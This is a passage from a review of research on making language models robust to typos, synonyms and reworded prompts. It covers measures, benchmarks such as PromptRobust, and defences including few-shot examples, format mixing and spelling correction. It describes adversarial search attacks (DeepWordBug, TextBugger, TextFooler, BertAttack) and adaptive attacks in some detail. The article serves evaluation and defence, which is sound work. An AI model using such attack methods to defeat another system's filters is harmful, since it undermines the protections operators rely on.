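# Defences that make language models robust to typos, synonyms and adversarial wording, and the evidence for them

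## What counts as robustness to wording, and how it is measured

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes in text and produces text in reply. People who use these models mistype, pick unexpected words and phrase the same request in different ways. Robustness to wording is the degree to which a model still gives correct answers when this happens. A *perturbation* is a change to the wording, spelling or layout of an input that should leave the correct answer the same.

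Suppose a film website has a model sort its reviews. The text that it sends to the model, the prompt, might come in any of these versions:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Clean | Is this review positive or negative? The plot was dull. |
| Typo | Is this review positive or negative? The plot was dlul. |
| Synonym | Is this review positive or negative? The plot was boring. |
| Paraphrase | Does this review express a positive or a negative opinion? The plot was dull. |

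The right answer is "negative" every time, and a person would have little trouble reading the second version, but models sometimes change their answer. To prevent this, software can correct the input before it reaches the model, developers can train the model on damaged text, or a system can run the model on many altered copies of the input and take a vote among its answers. Most of these defences require more computing or reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, so whether a defence works depends a good deal on what one chooses to measure.

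### How one wrong letter changes the input

Most language models process text as *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words, rather than as letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of pieces that are common in ordinary writing, and the model has learned a representation for each. A frequent word such as "reason" is usually one token. The typo "reaspn", made by hitting the key next to "o", is not in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into smaller pieces, perhaps "re", "asp" and "n" (the exact split varies between tokenisers). The model then receives three tokens that rarely appear together instead of one familiar token, and must infer the intended word from context.

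*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, that keyboard errors lengthened from 48 tokens to 63. With the errors, the model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the problem. Extra length alone does little harm. Swapping two neighbouring letters in 10% of the words lowered the open model Qwen3.5-9B's GSM8K score from 84.5% to 56.9%, but the model scored 84.0% when the researchers inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which add tokens but leave every word whole.

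The splitting of words into pieces does not fully explain the loss of accuracy either. Errors like those made by scanning software, which mistakes one character for a similar one, broke words up more than letter swaps did, but they harmed the larger Llama-3.3-70B less. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, its accuracy fell from 95% on clean text to 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps. The researchers' explanation is that scanning errors leave pieces that are common in the model's training data.

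A flaw in these maths results is that the letter swaps could also change numbers. Turning 48 apples into 84, for example, changes the problem itself. Among problems that models had solved in clean form, they got 77% wrong when the swap hit a numeral and 33% wrong when it did not. In some of that 77%, the right answer must have changed or become unrecoverable. Those edits are not perturbations by the definition above, and no defence could undo them.

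### Random errors and searched-for errors

The review prompt has two parts, an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative?") and an item (the review). A typo in the item can spoil only one answer, but a typo in the instruction can affect the answers for every review on the site. For this reason, *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) perturbs instructions, while most typo studies perturb items. The two kinds of result are not directly comparable. Testing a thousand reviews with one perturbed instruction produces a thousand answers but samples only one perturbation, and if that perturbation happens to be unusually harmful, it can sharply lower the overall score.

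A second choice is how to pick the errors. *Natural noise* consists of errors like those people make, chosen without looking for the ones that hurt the model most, so it suits testing how well a model will serve ordinary users. A *worst-case search* tries edits on a particular model and keeps those that make it perform worse, which is closer to what a spammer would do to get past a filter. A model can pass the first test and fail the second because the search needs only one edit that works, and a twenty-word sentence, with about a hundred letters, offers some 2,500 ways to replace a single letter.

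Tests of defences often use the same three search programs. These programs first targeted classifiers, models that sort a text into categories and score each category.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that only needs to send text to a model and see the scores. It first ranks the words by importance. The simplest ranking rule replaces each word in turn with a marker for "unknown word" and measures how far the score falls. Another rule compares the score for the text up to and including a word with the score for the text before it. A third makes the same comparison using the text from the word to the end, and a weighted sum can combine these two. DeepWordBug then makes a small spelling error in each of the highest-ranked words, without searching for the most damaging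 misspelling. For example, "computer" becomes "comptuer" (swap), "computnr" (substitution), "compter" (deletion) or "comnputer" (insertion). Over eight datasets, the attack cut the accuracy of a network that worked on whole words by 68% on average. Such networks kept a dictionary and treated any misspelling as an unknown word, so the attack in effect deleted the words that mattered. Modern tokenisers break a misspelled word into smaller pieces, so the model still receives some information about it.

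TextBugger, which Li and colleagues published in 2019, also ranks words by their effect on the score, but it tries five kinds of edit on each important word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a lookalike character (such as a zero for an "o") or a neighbouring one, and replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the edit that lowers the score most, then moves down the ranking until the model's answer changes.

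TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues in the same year, replaces words with correctly spelled synonyms, so a spelling corrector has nothing to correct. It ranks words by how much the model's score changes when each is deleted. For each word in turn, it draws candidate synonyms from a table of word similarities and discards those that are a different part of speech or that shift the sentence's meaning too far according to an automatic similarity measure. If any candidate flips the model's answer, TextFooler uses the one closest in meaning to the original; otherwise, it uses the one that lowers the score most and goes on to the next word. Its weak point is the similarity measure, which sometimes accepts replacements that a reader would not consider synonyms.

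Suppose someone runs TextFooler against a model, saves the altered sentences, installs a defence and finds that the model now gets most of them right. This shows only that the defence works on most of those sentences, which the search found by following the undefended model's scores. The defence changes the scores, so a fresh search would settle on different edits. Against a spelling corrector, for instance, it could look for a misspelling such as "dfull", which a reader of film reviews takes for "dull" but the corrector may turn into "full". A search run against the defended model is called an *adaptive attack*, and tests that don't include one provide little evidence about the worst case.

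This matters because edits transfer poorly between models. In the PromptRobust experiments, BertAttack, another synonym search, reduced the performance of the models it ran against by about 33% on average. The edits it found against ChatGPT reduced Flan-T5-large's performance by only 5% and UL2's by only 8%. Two fragile models raise the 33% average, so the comparison slightly overstates the difference. Still, adding a defence produces a different model, so reusing edits found against the undefended one would make almost any defence look good.

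### Accuracy, performance drop and spread

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that a system answers correctly. When testing a defence, clean accuracy should be measured with the defence switched on, because users whose inputs contain no errors also get the defended system. *Robust accuracy* is the share of perturbed inputs that the system answers correctly. It can be interpreted only alongside the kind and amount of perturbation.

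PromptRobust introduced a measure that joins the two, the *performance drop rate* or PDR:

PDR = 1 − (perturbed accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

A PDR of 0 means that the perturbation did no harm, 0.5 that it halved the accuracy, and a negative value that accuracy rose. Because it is relative, PDR allows comparison between a task on which models score 90% and one on which they score 40%. The same property makes it treacherous for judging defences. Take a made-up case:

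| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Defended | 80% | 64% | 0.20 |

PDR has improved by more than a third, but mostly because clean accuracy fell. If the defence had gained the same 4 points on perturbed inputs without losing accuracy on clean ones, PDR would have been 0.29, which looks worse. Which system gives more right answers depends on the share of inputs that are perturbed. If that share is *p*, the undefended system averages 90 − 30*p* per cent and the defended one 80 − 16*p*. The defended system does better when 14*p* exceeds 10, that is, when more than about 71% of inputs are perturbed. In general, the break-even share is the clean loss divided by the sum of the clean loss and the perturbed gain, here 10 ÷ (10 + 4).

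Few settings come near 71%. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, cite an estimate that roughly 14% of health search queries contain typos. At that share the undefended system would average 85.8% and the defended one 77.8%. It is even possible for PDR to improve while everything gets worse. A defence that left 60% clean and 54% robust accuracy would have a PDR of 0.10, and nobody should install it. (An operator who expects deliberate attack, or for whom one error on a perturbed input is much costlier than one on a clean input, may of course weigh things differently.)

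Changes in prompt format need a different measure, because no format is the clean version from which to measure a drop in accuracy. A prompt can have "Question:" or "QUESTION -" before the question, for example, and neither is the original. *Spread* is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy on one task across a set of prompt formats. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure called range. When prompts were padded with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, the range averaged 21.6 points for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Adding formats can increase the spread but not reduce it, so two spreads are comparable only over the same set of formats. A low spread also does not imply high accuracy, since a model that is equally bad in every format has a spread of zero.

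Accuracy on clean text is also no substitute for measuring robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 open models at recognising what the user of an assistant wants. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3 points. The test used only 500 requests and one random draw of typos, so the exact ratio is not very reliable, though the mismatch between the accuracy and robustness rankings is probably more so.

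All these measures also depend on the grading being correct. In one experiment on Anthropic's Claude models, the experimenters injected typos into BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, at rates of up to 16%. Models mostly held up at about 3%, which the experimenters took to be the human rate. At 16%, the accuracy of Opus, the larger model, dropped by 9%, while that of Haiku, the smaller one, rose by 22%. Haiku's answers got shorter as the typos increased, which counts against the first explanation, that hard-to-read text made it try harder, as awkward fonts are supposed to do for students. Small models from other families showed no such rise, and Haiku lost accuracy on two other benchmarks, as the other models did.

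Haiku's score rose with typos because of a flaw in the grading, which was visible in the logs. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, but the grading program checked only the last. As typos increased, Haiku switched in about 20% of cases to writing a single block, which the program then graded. When the experimenters graded every block, the rise disappeared. The original grading had understated Haiku's score on prompts without typos, so typos had only appeared to improve its coding. Changing the grading program alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a bigger change than most defences achieve. A defence that makes replies tidier could also raise scores without making the model more robust, which is a reason to examine replies as well as scores.

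### What ordinary typos cost recent models

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed their typos to be realistic. Their program, MulTypo, uses the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It picks long words more often than short ones and favours the middle and end of a word. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring key, inserts a letter, deletes one, or swaps two. It swaps only letters typed with different hands, because that is how such slips arise. It leaves numbers unchanged, whether written in digits or words. The researchers added typos to the test items but not the instructions. On average, English-speaking judges found 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 when the program ignored the keyboard layout.

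The tests covered 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with up to 13 billion parameters: nine in their raw form and the same nine after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). With typos in 10% of the words, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their clean-input score, a PDR of roughly 0.04 to 0.10. The loss fell from 9.9% in the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% in the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% in OLMo, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Putting more worked examples in the prompt raised scores but left the gap between clean and misspelled input about the same.

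Averages hide large differences between tasks and languages. Performance on judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly fell at the 10% rate, while performance on maths word problems fell a good deal at the higher rates. The Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but gained 2% in English, so an English-only test can easily miss the problem.

Scores also depend on how the typos are generated. With errors in 70% of words, one Gemma model scored 38.8 on the maths problems under MulTypo's typos and 12.0 under typos that ignored the keyboard layout. The researchers suspect that realistic typos are easier for models because they are common in training text. Much of the older literature used typos that ignored the keyboard layout, so its figures may overstate how much ordinary users' typos reduce a model's performance.

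Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, used MulTypo and a second program that rewrites text in the style of people who speak English as a second language (ESL), covering eight first languages. They gave four models each question in four forms: clean, learner-style, misspelled, and both. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, the heaviest typos lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 91.0%, a loss of 5.8 points, and the Arabic-style rewriting lowered it to 71.7%, a loss of 25.1. Together they lowered accuracy by 32.2 points, close to the 30.9-point sum of the separate losses. The combined loss was typically close to the sum on GSM8K, but on conversational tasks it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller. Testing one kind of variation at a time would therefore understate the loss for a learner who also mistypes.

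A large part of the 25-point loss may come from rewrites that changed the task. Liu and colleagues' raters judged that only 60% to 73% of the learner-style rewrites still contained the original task, depending on the learner's first language. For prompts with typos, the figure was 88.3% at the lightest setting and 63.3% at the heaviest. Romanou and colleagues asked their judges a narrower question, whether one could still reach the same correct answer, and the judges said yes in 99.8% of cases. GPT-5.2's results suggest that most problems with typos remained solvable, since it could hardly have kept 91% on GSM8K if a third of them had become unsolvable.

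At first sight, the health study's results seem the most encouraging of the group. Joshi and colleagues tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical classifier, on sorting tweets by sentiment and medical abstracts by condition. They also tested the GPT and Llama models on answering questions about patients' notes. They altered the texts by adding typos, substituting words that sound alike ("heel" for "heal") and deleting words, each at three strengths. Performance rose or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons (56%), and Joshi and colleagues report notable robustness.

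Of the 270 comparisons, 44% showed a loss of 5% or more, and 15 showed a loss of over half. The comparisons also appear to come from only 72 test conditions, each counted three or four times under different scoring formulas, so they are weaker evidence than 270 independent tests would be. Deleting words did the most damage, as expected, but deletion can remove the answer, so it hardly belongs in a measure of robustness to wording. The finding that typos and sound-alikes did comparatively little harm still holds.

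For the large commercial models the 2026 results look like this, with PDR worked out from the published accuracies:

| Model | Test | Typos | Clean | With typos | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Six multiple-choice sets, Romanou and colleagues | Heavy, about half of words | 78.6% | 74.4% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | The same six sets | Heavy, about half of words | 74.0% | 64.7% | 0.13 |
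| GPT-5.2 | GSM8K, Liu and colleagues | MulTypo, lightest setting | 96.8% | 95.5% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | GSM8K | MulTypo, heaviest setting | 96.8% | 91.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Four question sets, Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Wrong neighbouring key in 10% of words | 90.8% | 81.5% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | The same four sets | Wrong neighbouring key in 10% of words | 90.5% | 75.8% | 0.16 |

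Strong models still lose about one to fifteen points to typos, and the amount depends at least as much on the task as on the model. GPT-5.2 lost little accuracy to light typos in maths problems, but the heaviest typos cut its score from 78.4% to 52.9% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as using a given keyword. The typo may well be in the keyword itself.

The last two rows are odd because a light dose of typos lowered GPT-5.4's score more than a heavy dose lowered Claude Opus 4.5's. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since each figure rests on 400 answers, which gives a margin of three or four points either way. Typos in numbers are a likelier explanation, because the GPT-5.4 test allowed them, while Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of equations and MulTypo skips numbers. But they cannot explain why GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, lost only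 4 points on maths under these keyboard errors and 16 on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks in which numbers play little part.

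## Writing prompts differently: the PromptRobust benchmark and later tests

The easiest way to try to make a model less sensitive to errors is to change the prompt, which requires no new software or training. A developer can add examples, reword the instruction or warn the model about typos. PromptRobust, the 2023 benchmark in which Zhu and colleagues attacked instructions rather than test items, was an early and broad test of such choices. Its models are now several generations old, so its figures apply only to the models of 2023.

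### How PromptRobust attacked instructions

For each dataset, the researchers wrote ten task-oriented instructions, which describe the job ("Evaluate the sentiment of the given text"), and ten role-oriented ones, which give the model a part to play ("In the role of a sentiment analysis tool"). Each instruction had a *zero-shot* version, with no worked examples, and a *few-shot* version, with three examples drawn at random from the training data. The researchers attacked only the three prompts in each of these four groups that scored best before being altered.

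The 13 datasets covered eight tasks, including judging sentiment and grammar, spotting duplicate questions, translating, and solving maths problems. The seven attacks misspelled or replaced words in the instruction, added irrelevant text to it, or reworded it entirely. Producing one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through a dataset on average. Combining 12 prompts, 13 datasets, seven attacks and five models would have made 5,460 adversarial prompts, but two of the models gave meaningless output on four datasets, which removed 672 and left 4,788.

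Five people compared 100 of the altered instructions with the originals and accepted about 85% or more as having the same meaning. They were fairly generous, accepting "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", in which "answer" had replaced "question", but they rejected an instruction to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" instead of choosing between them. When the researchers left out the unacceptable prompts, no attack's average PDR changed by more than 0.04, so nonsensical instructions do not explain most of the losses.

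### Losses by model and by attack

The average performance drop rate was 0.69 for Vicuna-13B, 0.51 for the 13B chat version of Llama 2, 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.13 for Flan-T5-large, and 0.08 for UL2 and GPT-4. Three further open models did so badly with clean prompts that Zhu and colleagues did not attack them.

The two highest figures are hard to interpret because Vicuna and Llama 2 often failed even with clean prompts. Vicuna classified 21% of film reviews correctly, and Llama 2 scored 15% on a dataset for judging whether a sentence answers a question. Guessing would give about 50% on either, so most of the replies probably contained neither of the permitted answers. For models like these, PDR may depend more on the form of the reply than on any misreading of the altered words.

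GPT-4's PDR of 0.08 is weak evidence of robustness because the researchers did not search for edits that hurt GPT-4. That search would have needed too many paid queries, so they reused the instructions that the attacks had found against ChatGPT, and such edits transfer poorly between models. UL2's identical score is stronger evidence because the attacks were run against UL2 itself. Even the reused edits hurt GPT-4's performance when they replaced whole words. Its PDR under BertAttack was 0.27, higher than the 0.21 for Flan-T5-large, which the attack targeted directly.

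GPT-4 did much worse when both the instruction and the item were altered. On AdvGLUE, a collection of items altered to mislead models, it scored 66.9% with clean instructions, 24.6% with instructions altered by BertAttack and 10.7% with those altered by TextFooler. On some tasks with two possible answers it scored zero, far below what guessing would produce, most likely because it had stopped replying with the permitted labels.

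The table gives average PDR by attack. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, covers only Flan-T5-large, UL2 and ChatGPT, the three models that performed well on most clean prompts and were also tested with adversarial prompts searched for separately on each model.

| Level | Attack | Change to the instruction | PDR, six models | PDR, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Misspells words ("instructorr") | 0.21 | 0.09 |
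| Character | DeepWordBug | Misspells words ("iestructor") | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Word | TextFooler | Replaces words ("answer" becomes "address") | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Word | BertAttack | Replaces words ("answer" becomes "sum") | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Sentence | CheckList | Adds ten random letters and digits | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Sentence | StressTest | Adds a phrase such as "and false is not true" | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Semantic | Translation | Rewords the instruction by way of another language | 0.22 | 0.14 |

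The loss from word-level attacks is 39% in the paper's introduction but 33% in its results table and analysis. Among the three more robust models, misspelled instructions reduced performance by less than a tenth relative to clean prompts, and replaced words reduced it by more than a fifth. Some of the loss from replaced words comes from bad synonyms that change the instruction, such as "calculate the address".

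To find out why the edits lowered accuracy, the researchers estimated how strongly each word influenced the model's answer. In one case, influence had shifted from "awful", the word that revealed the review's sentiment, to the misspelling "Qetermine". This example illustrates the explanation more than it tests it. But adding the irrelevant text "and true is true" raised accuracy on some datasets, apparently because it increased the influence of the answer labels.

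### Worked examples, roles and safe words

PromptRobust's most useful result for people who write prompts is that adding worked examples usually made prompts more robust. The average performance drop rate (PDR) was 0.33 for zero-shot task prompts and 0.34 for zero-shot role prompts, but 0.21 for both kinds with three examples. On a set of possibly duplicate questions, examples cut the PDR of task prompts from 0.43 to 0.16. They failed to help only with task prompts on the smallest dataset (71 items), where PDR went from 0.36 to 0.37.

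Examples probably help because they show the same task that the instruction describes. The attacks targeted the instruction, so a model that could not interpret "Qetermine" still had three example reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative".

It is less certain that few-shot prompts also gave more right answers under attack, because PDR measures the drop relative to clean accuracy, which Zhu and colleagues report by model and dataset but not by kind of prompt. If a zero-shot prompt had a clean accuracy of 80%, a PDR of 0.33 would reduce it to about 54% under attack. A few-shot prompt with a PDR of 0.21 would end up at the same score if its clean accuracy were 68%. In this example, the few-shot prompt would do better under attack unless adding the examples lowered clean accuracy by 12 points or more. This estimate is rough because the published PDRs are averages over very different models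 and tasks.

A loss of that size seems unlikely, since in the tests by Zhao and colleagues up to three examples raised clean accuracy for the Gemma and Qwen models. The OLMo models gained nothing and sometimes got worse. Extra examples did not reduce the loss from typos in the questions. An example can make up for a garbled instruction because it demonstrates the same task, but it contains no information about the word a user mistyped in a new question.

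Assigning a role made almost no difference in PromptRobust, with or without examples. The search for safe words also produced no practical advice. For two datasets, the researchers divided the adversarial prompts found against Flan-T5-large into vulnerable ones, which reduced performance by more than 10%, and robust ones, then counted the words in each group. In the grammar dataset, "answering" was more common in the robust prompts and "answer" in the vulnerable ones. In the paraphrase dataset, the same words were common in both groups. The researchers warn against judging a word apart from its context.

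The paper ends with three countermeasures that Zhu and colleagues proposed but did not test:

- preprocessing the input, for example by checking its spelling or rephrasing it
- including low-quality text in pre-training, so that the model learns from errors
- better fine-tuning

PromptRobust offers some indirect evidence for the third. On film reviews, the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions, withstood altered prompts better than the raw version. This advantage does not seem to extend to typos in the test items. In many of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, instruction-tuned models lost at least as many points as the raw models they came from.

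### Varying the layout of the examples

The examples in a few-shot prompt normally share one layout, and a model may come to depend on it. In *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with Mixture of Formats, a method that gives each example a different layout. One example might begin with "Question:" and the next with "QUESTION -". The prompt also asks the model to rewrite each example in another layout. The idea comes from computer vision, where training on pictures in many styles discourages a model from associating a style with an answer.

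They tested four open models on 16 datasets. For each dataset they built ten ordinary prompts, each with five examples in a single layout, and ten mixed ones, and compared the spreads. For Llama 3 70B, the largest of the four models, they published these ranges (the spreads are worked out from them):

| Task | Ordinary prompts, worst to best | Spread | Mixed prompts, worst to best | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
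| Sorting stereotypes into four types | 81.1–86.0% | 4.9 | 88.0–90.0% | 2.0 |
| Detecting stereotypes | 13.9–22.9% | 9.0 | 71.2–79.5% | 8.3 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 24.8–52.4% | 27.6 | 46.4–53.5% | 7.1 |
| Judging how two sentences relate | 62.4–83.9% | 21.5 | 78.7–85.1% | 6.4 |
| Classifying toxic tweets | 44.3–66.6% | 22.3 | 47.9–63.9% | 16.0 |
| Counting words that contain a given letter | 47.2–50.7% | 3.5 | 47.5–51.2% | 3.7 |

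Results with the worst layout improved on all six tasks, which matters to developers who cannot test every layout. Results elsewhere were less consistent. Three models each had at least one dataset on which ordinary prompts had the smaller spread, and Ngweta and colleagues do not know why. Average accuracy over the ten prompts, which they report for five tasks on each of the four models, rose in 12 of the 20 cases and fell in eight. The largest fall was 8.5 points, for Falcon 11B on judging how two sentences relate.

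In the second row of the table, accuracy rose by more than 50 points in both the worst and the best layout, while the spread hardly changed. The model scored 14% to 23% in all ten ordinary layouts, so the choice of layout doesn't explain its low accuracy. Perhaps it was not giving its answers in the expected form, and something in the mixed prompt corrected that. The mixed prompt both varies the layouts and asks the model to rewrite the examples, and the experiment did not test these changes separately. Any rewriting the model does would also make its reply longer and more expensive. Since only the layout changed, the results are not direct evidence about typos or synonyms.

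### Misspelled instructions in translation prompts

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) found in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* that writing a prompt in correct English matters less than which prompt the writer starts from. This is relevant to the many prompt writers who learned English as a second language and might be advised to get their English right.

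In a later test, researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, four instructions that teams had used in a translation competition, and tested them on three language pairs. They then altered the instructions in seven ways, leaving the language names and the text to be translated unchanged. Spelling errors based on those of learners and native speakers turned "Translate this" into "Tranzlate dhiss". Phrase errors produced instructions such as "Make this text in [language]". Other versions imitated phonetic spelling or the casual style of a hurried user, combined two kinds of error, or changed letters at random.

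For each kind of error, the researchers calculated the correlation between translation quality and how closely the damaged instruction resembled the original. A value near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the damage grew. The correlation was 0.77 for random letter changes, 0.75 for phonetic spelling, 0.49 for realistic spelling errors and 0.18 for phrase errors. With one of the four prompts, phrase errors were associated with better translations. These correlations don't measure how much quality fell.

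For most of the realistic errors, translation quality differed more between the four original prompts than between clean and damaged versions of the same prompt, so a good prompt with a few mistakes could work better than a poor one with none. Which prompt worked well depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini did well with a prompt divided by "###" marks, while other models copied parts of it into their replies. Another prompt was the best of the four for Qwen 2.5 and EuroLLM but made Gemini translate into the wrong language more often. The two shorter prompts were less affected by errors overall, probably because they contain less text to misspell.

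Schmidtová and colleagues read the worst-scoring outputs and found that the translations themselves had often changed little. The models had added other text, such as a remark introducing the translation, a repeat of the source sentence or an explanation of the choice of words. A person would still find the translation, but an automatic scorer, or a program that passes the reply on to a customer, would not. GPT-4o-mini was an exception because its lower scores more often reflected worse translation. Some models translated correctly even when most letters of the instruction were wrong, evidently because the intact language names and source text were enough to identify the task. This would not be true of an instruction with less obvious context.

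### Warning the model about errors

A prompt can also tell the model that the text may contain mistakes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini by adding a note to hand-written prompts that described the kind of error in the test data. This is a favourable test for the warning, since a real developer seldom knows in advance which errors will come. They compared the warning only with their own optimised prompts, which nearly always did better. Their results for plain hand-written prompts allow a more useful comparison:

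| Classification task | Errors in the text | Plain prompt | Prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | Typos and stray characters | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Product reviews | Synonyms and rewording | 83.0% | 75.6% |
| Film reviews, five grades | Typos and stray characters | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Film reviews, five grades | Synonyms and rewording | 41.6% | 40.4% |
| Types of question | Typos and stray characters | 63.3% | 52.5% |
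| Types of question | Synonyms and rewording | 59.2% | 55.8% |

Accuracy was lower with the warning in five of six cases. When the task was to simplify a text, scores were also lower with the warning for five of six kinds of error, though summaries scored slightly higher with it. The paper labels the columns of plain-prompt results inconsistently, so the results for typos are less certain than those for rewording. The test used one small model and did not measure the warning's effect on clean text, so it does not establish that warnings do harm in general, but it does give developers a reason to test a warning before relying on it.

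It is unclear why a correct warning would fail to help. The warning may add little to what the model can already detect from the text. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put typos into legal exam questions and found that models explicitly notice them. A model may also notice a typo without knowing which word the writer meant.

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant sentences can reduce the errors they cause, according to the survey of earlier work in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025). The model loses nothing by leaving those sentences out, but it usually still needs a misspelled word, so the same instruction makes little sense for typos.

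*Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model of the same name, gives a more specific instruction for spellings that are truly ambiguous. It told a model to assume the most likely meaning when that was safe, and to ask when a wrong guess could make the answer unhelpful. In one example, an Arabic prompt asks for traffic data in an area whose name means "sport", which may be Riyadh misspelled with one extra letter. The developers used the instruction to generate training answers but did not measure how well it worked as a defence. They left those answers out of the final training because the model no longer had the weakness they were meant to fix.

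### Searching for a robust prompt

A program can write many prompts and keep those that do well on damaged text, so that no one has to guess what makes a prompt robust. PGO, a method proposed by Shi and colleagues, does this in five rounds using GPT-3.5. The model first rewrites some training texts to lower the score without changing their meaning. It then describes how the rewritten texts differ from the originals and uses that description to draft new instructions. The draft that scores best on the damaged texts goes into the next round.

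On six classification datasets with damaged text, PGO's prompts averaged 74.3% with GPT-3.5, against 72.9% for hand-written ones. (The paper reports 73.2% for PGO, but its individual results average 74.3%.) On three of those datasets with GPT-4o-mini, PGO's prompts averaged 64.0% and hand-written ones 62.5%. These gains of about 1.5 points are small compared with the differences among PGO's own best prompts, whose scores on two of the datasets had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.2 points. Summaries improved more, with their score for overlap with reference summaries rising from about 15 to between 21 and 22 on a scale of 0 to 100.

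On clean classification data, PGO's prompts matched or came close to the best alternative. The search runs once per task and used a modest number of tokens, between 26,000 and about a million. Simply showing the prompt-writing model a large mixture of damaged texts worked less well, producing prompts that averaged 72.3%, slightly below the hand-written ones.

A prompt optimised for one model can work badly on another. EvoPrompt, an earlier method that improves prompts by repeated variation and selection, scored 1.5% with GPT-3.5 at sorting questions into six types. EvoPrompt had developed its instruction on a smaller model, Alpaca 7B, and the instruction left out some of the six labels. This omission was the main cause of the low score, rather than damaged text, and the prompt would probably have failed on clean questions too.

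*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) presents a method that chooses a prompt separately for each question. It uses the model's internal values to compute which of several prompts should tolerate the largest change to the input. The experiment measured only how often the final answers were right, not how much they varied when the input changed, so it did not test whether the chosen prompts are more stable. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services do not normally provide.

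### What OpenAI tells developers

OpenAI's advice to its customers reflects little of this research. *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its current models, covers tone, finishing long tasks, coding style and web page design. It doesn't discuss typos, synonyms or how to word instructions when the input is noisy, and it cites no measurements for the prompts it recommends. OpenAI's more general guide, *Prompt engineering*, describes prompting as "a mix of art and science".

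The advice on length in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* comes closest to matching the experiments. The guide recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired result, and warns that instructions carried over from older models can add noise. Shorter prompts held up better against misspelling in the translation experiment, although it used only four prompts and much older models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that role definitions are back at the top of the recommended structure. They may well be useful for setting tone or scope, but PromptRobust gives no reason to expect them to protect against errors.

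One of OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-6.2, offered for unclear details in general, tells the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and to state them. This might also help with ambiguous typos, since a user who mistyped "Riyadh" would at least see which place the model thought they meant.

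## Correcting spelling with a separate model before the input is read

A developer can also use a separate program to correct the spelling in what users type, without changing the prompt. The model then receives only the corrected text. This is a form of *input normalisation*, which means rewriting an input into a standard form before the model answers. One corrector can serve many models without retraining, but it may change words that were already correct.

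Two experiments, in 2019 and 2020, tested spelling correction against deliberate attacks. Both used it to defend BERT, a Google language model that researchers fine-tuned to sort text into categories.

### A recogniser that ignores the order of inner letters

Most people can easily read "beuatiful" because its first and last letters are in place. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) builds its defence on a 2017 design that exploits this. The recogniser describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. Swapping inner letters doesn't change the description, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" get the same one, while dropping or adding an inner letter changes one count. A small neural network reads the descriptions in a sentence in both directions and picks the most likely intended word at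 each position from a list of 10,000. The researchers trained it by adding random errors to film reviews and having it restore the original words.

For a word outside its list, the recogniser usually returns "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways to back off:

- *pass-through*, which hands on the word as typed
- *neutral*, which replaces it with "a", a word that gives no clue to whether a review is positive
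- *background*, which consults a second recogniser with a list of about 78,000 words, trained on more reviews

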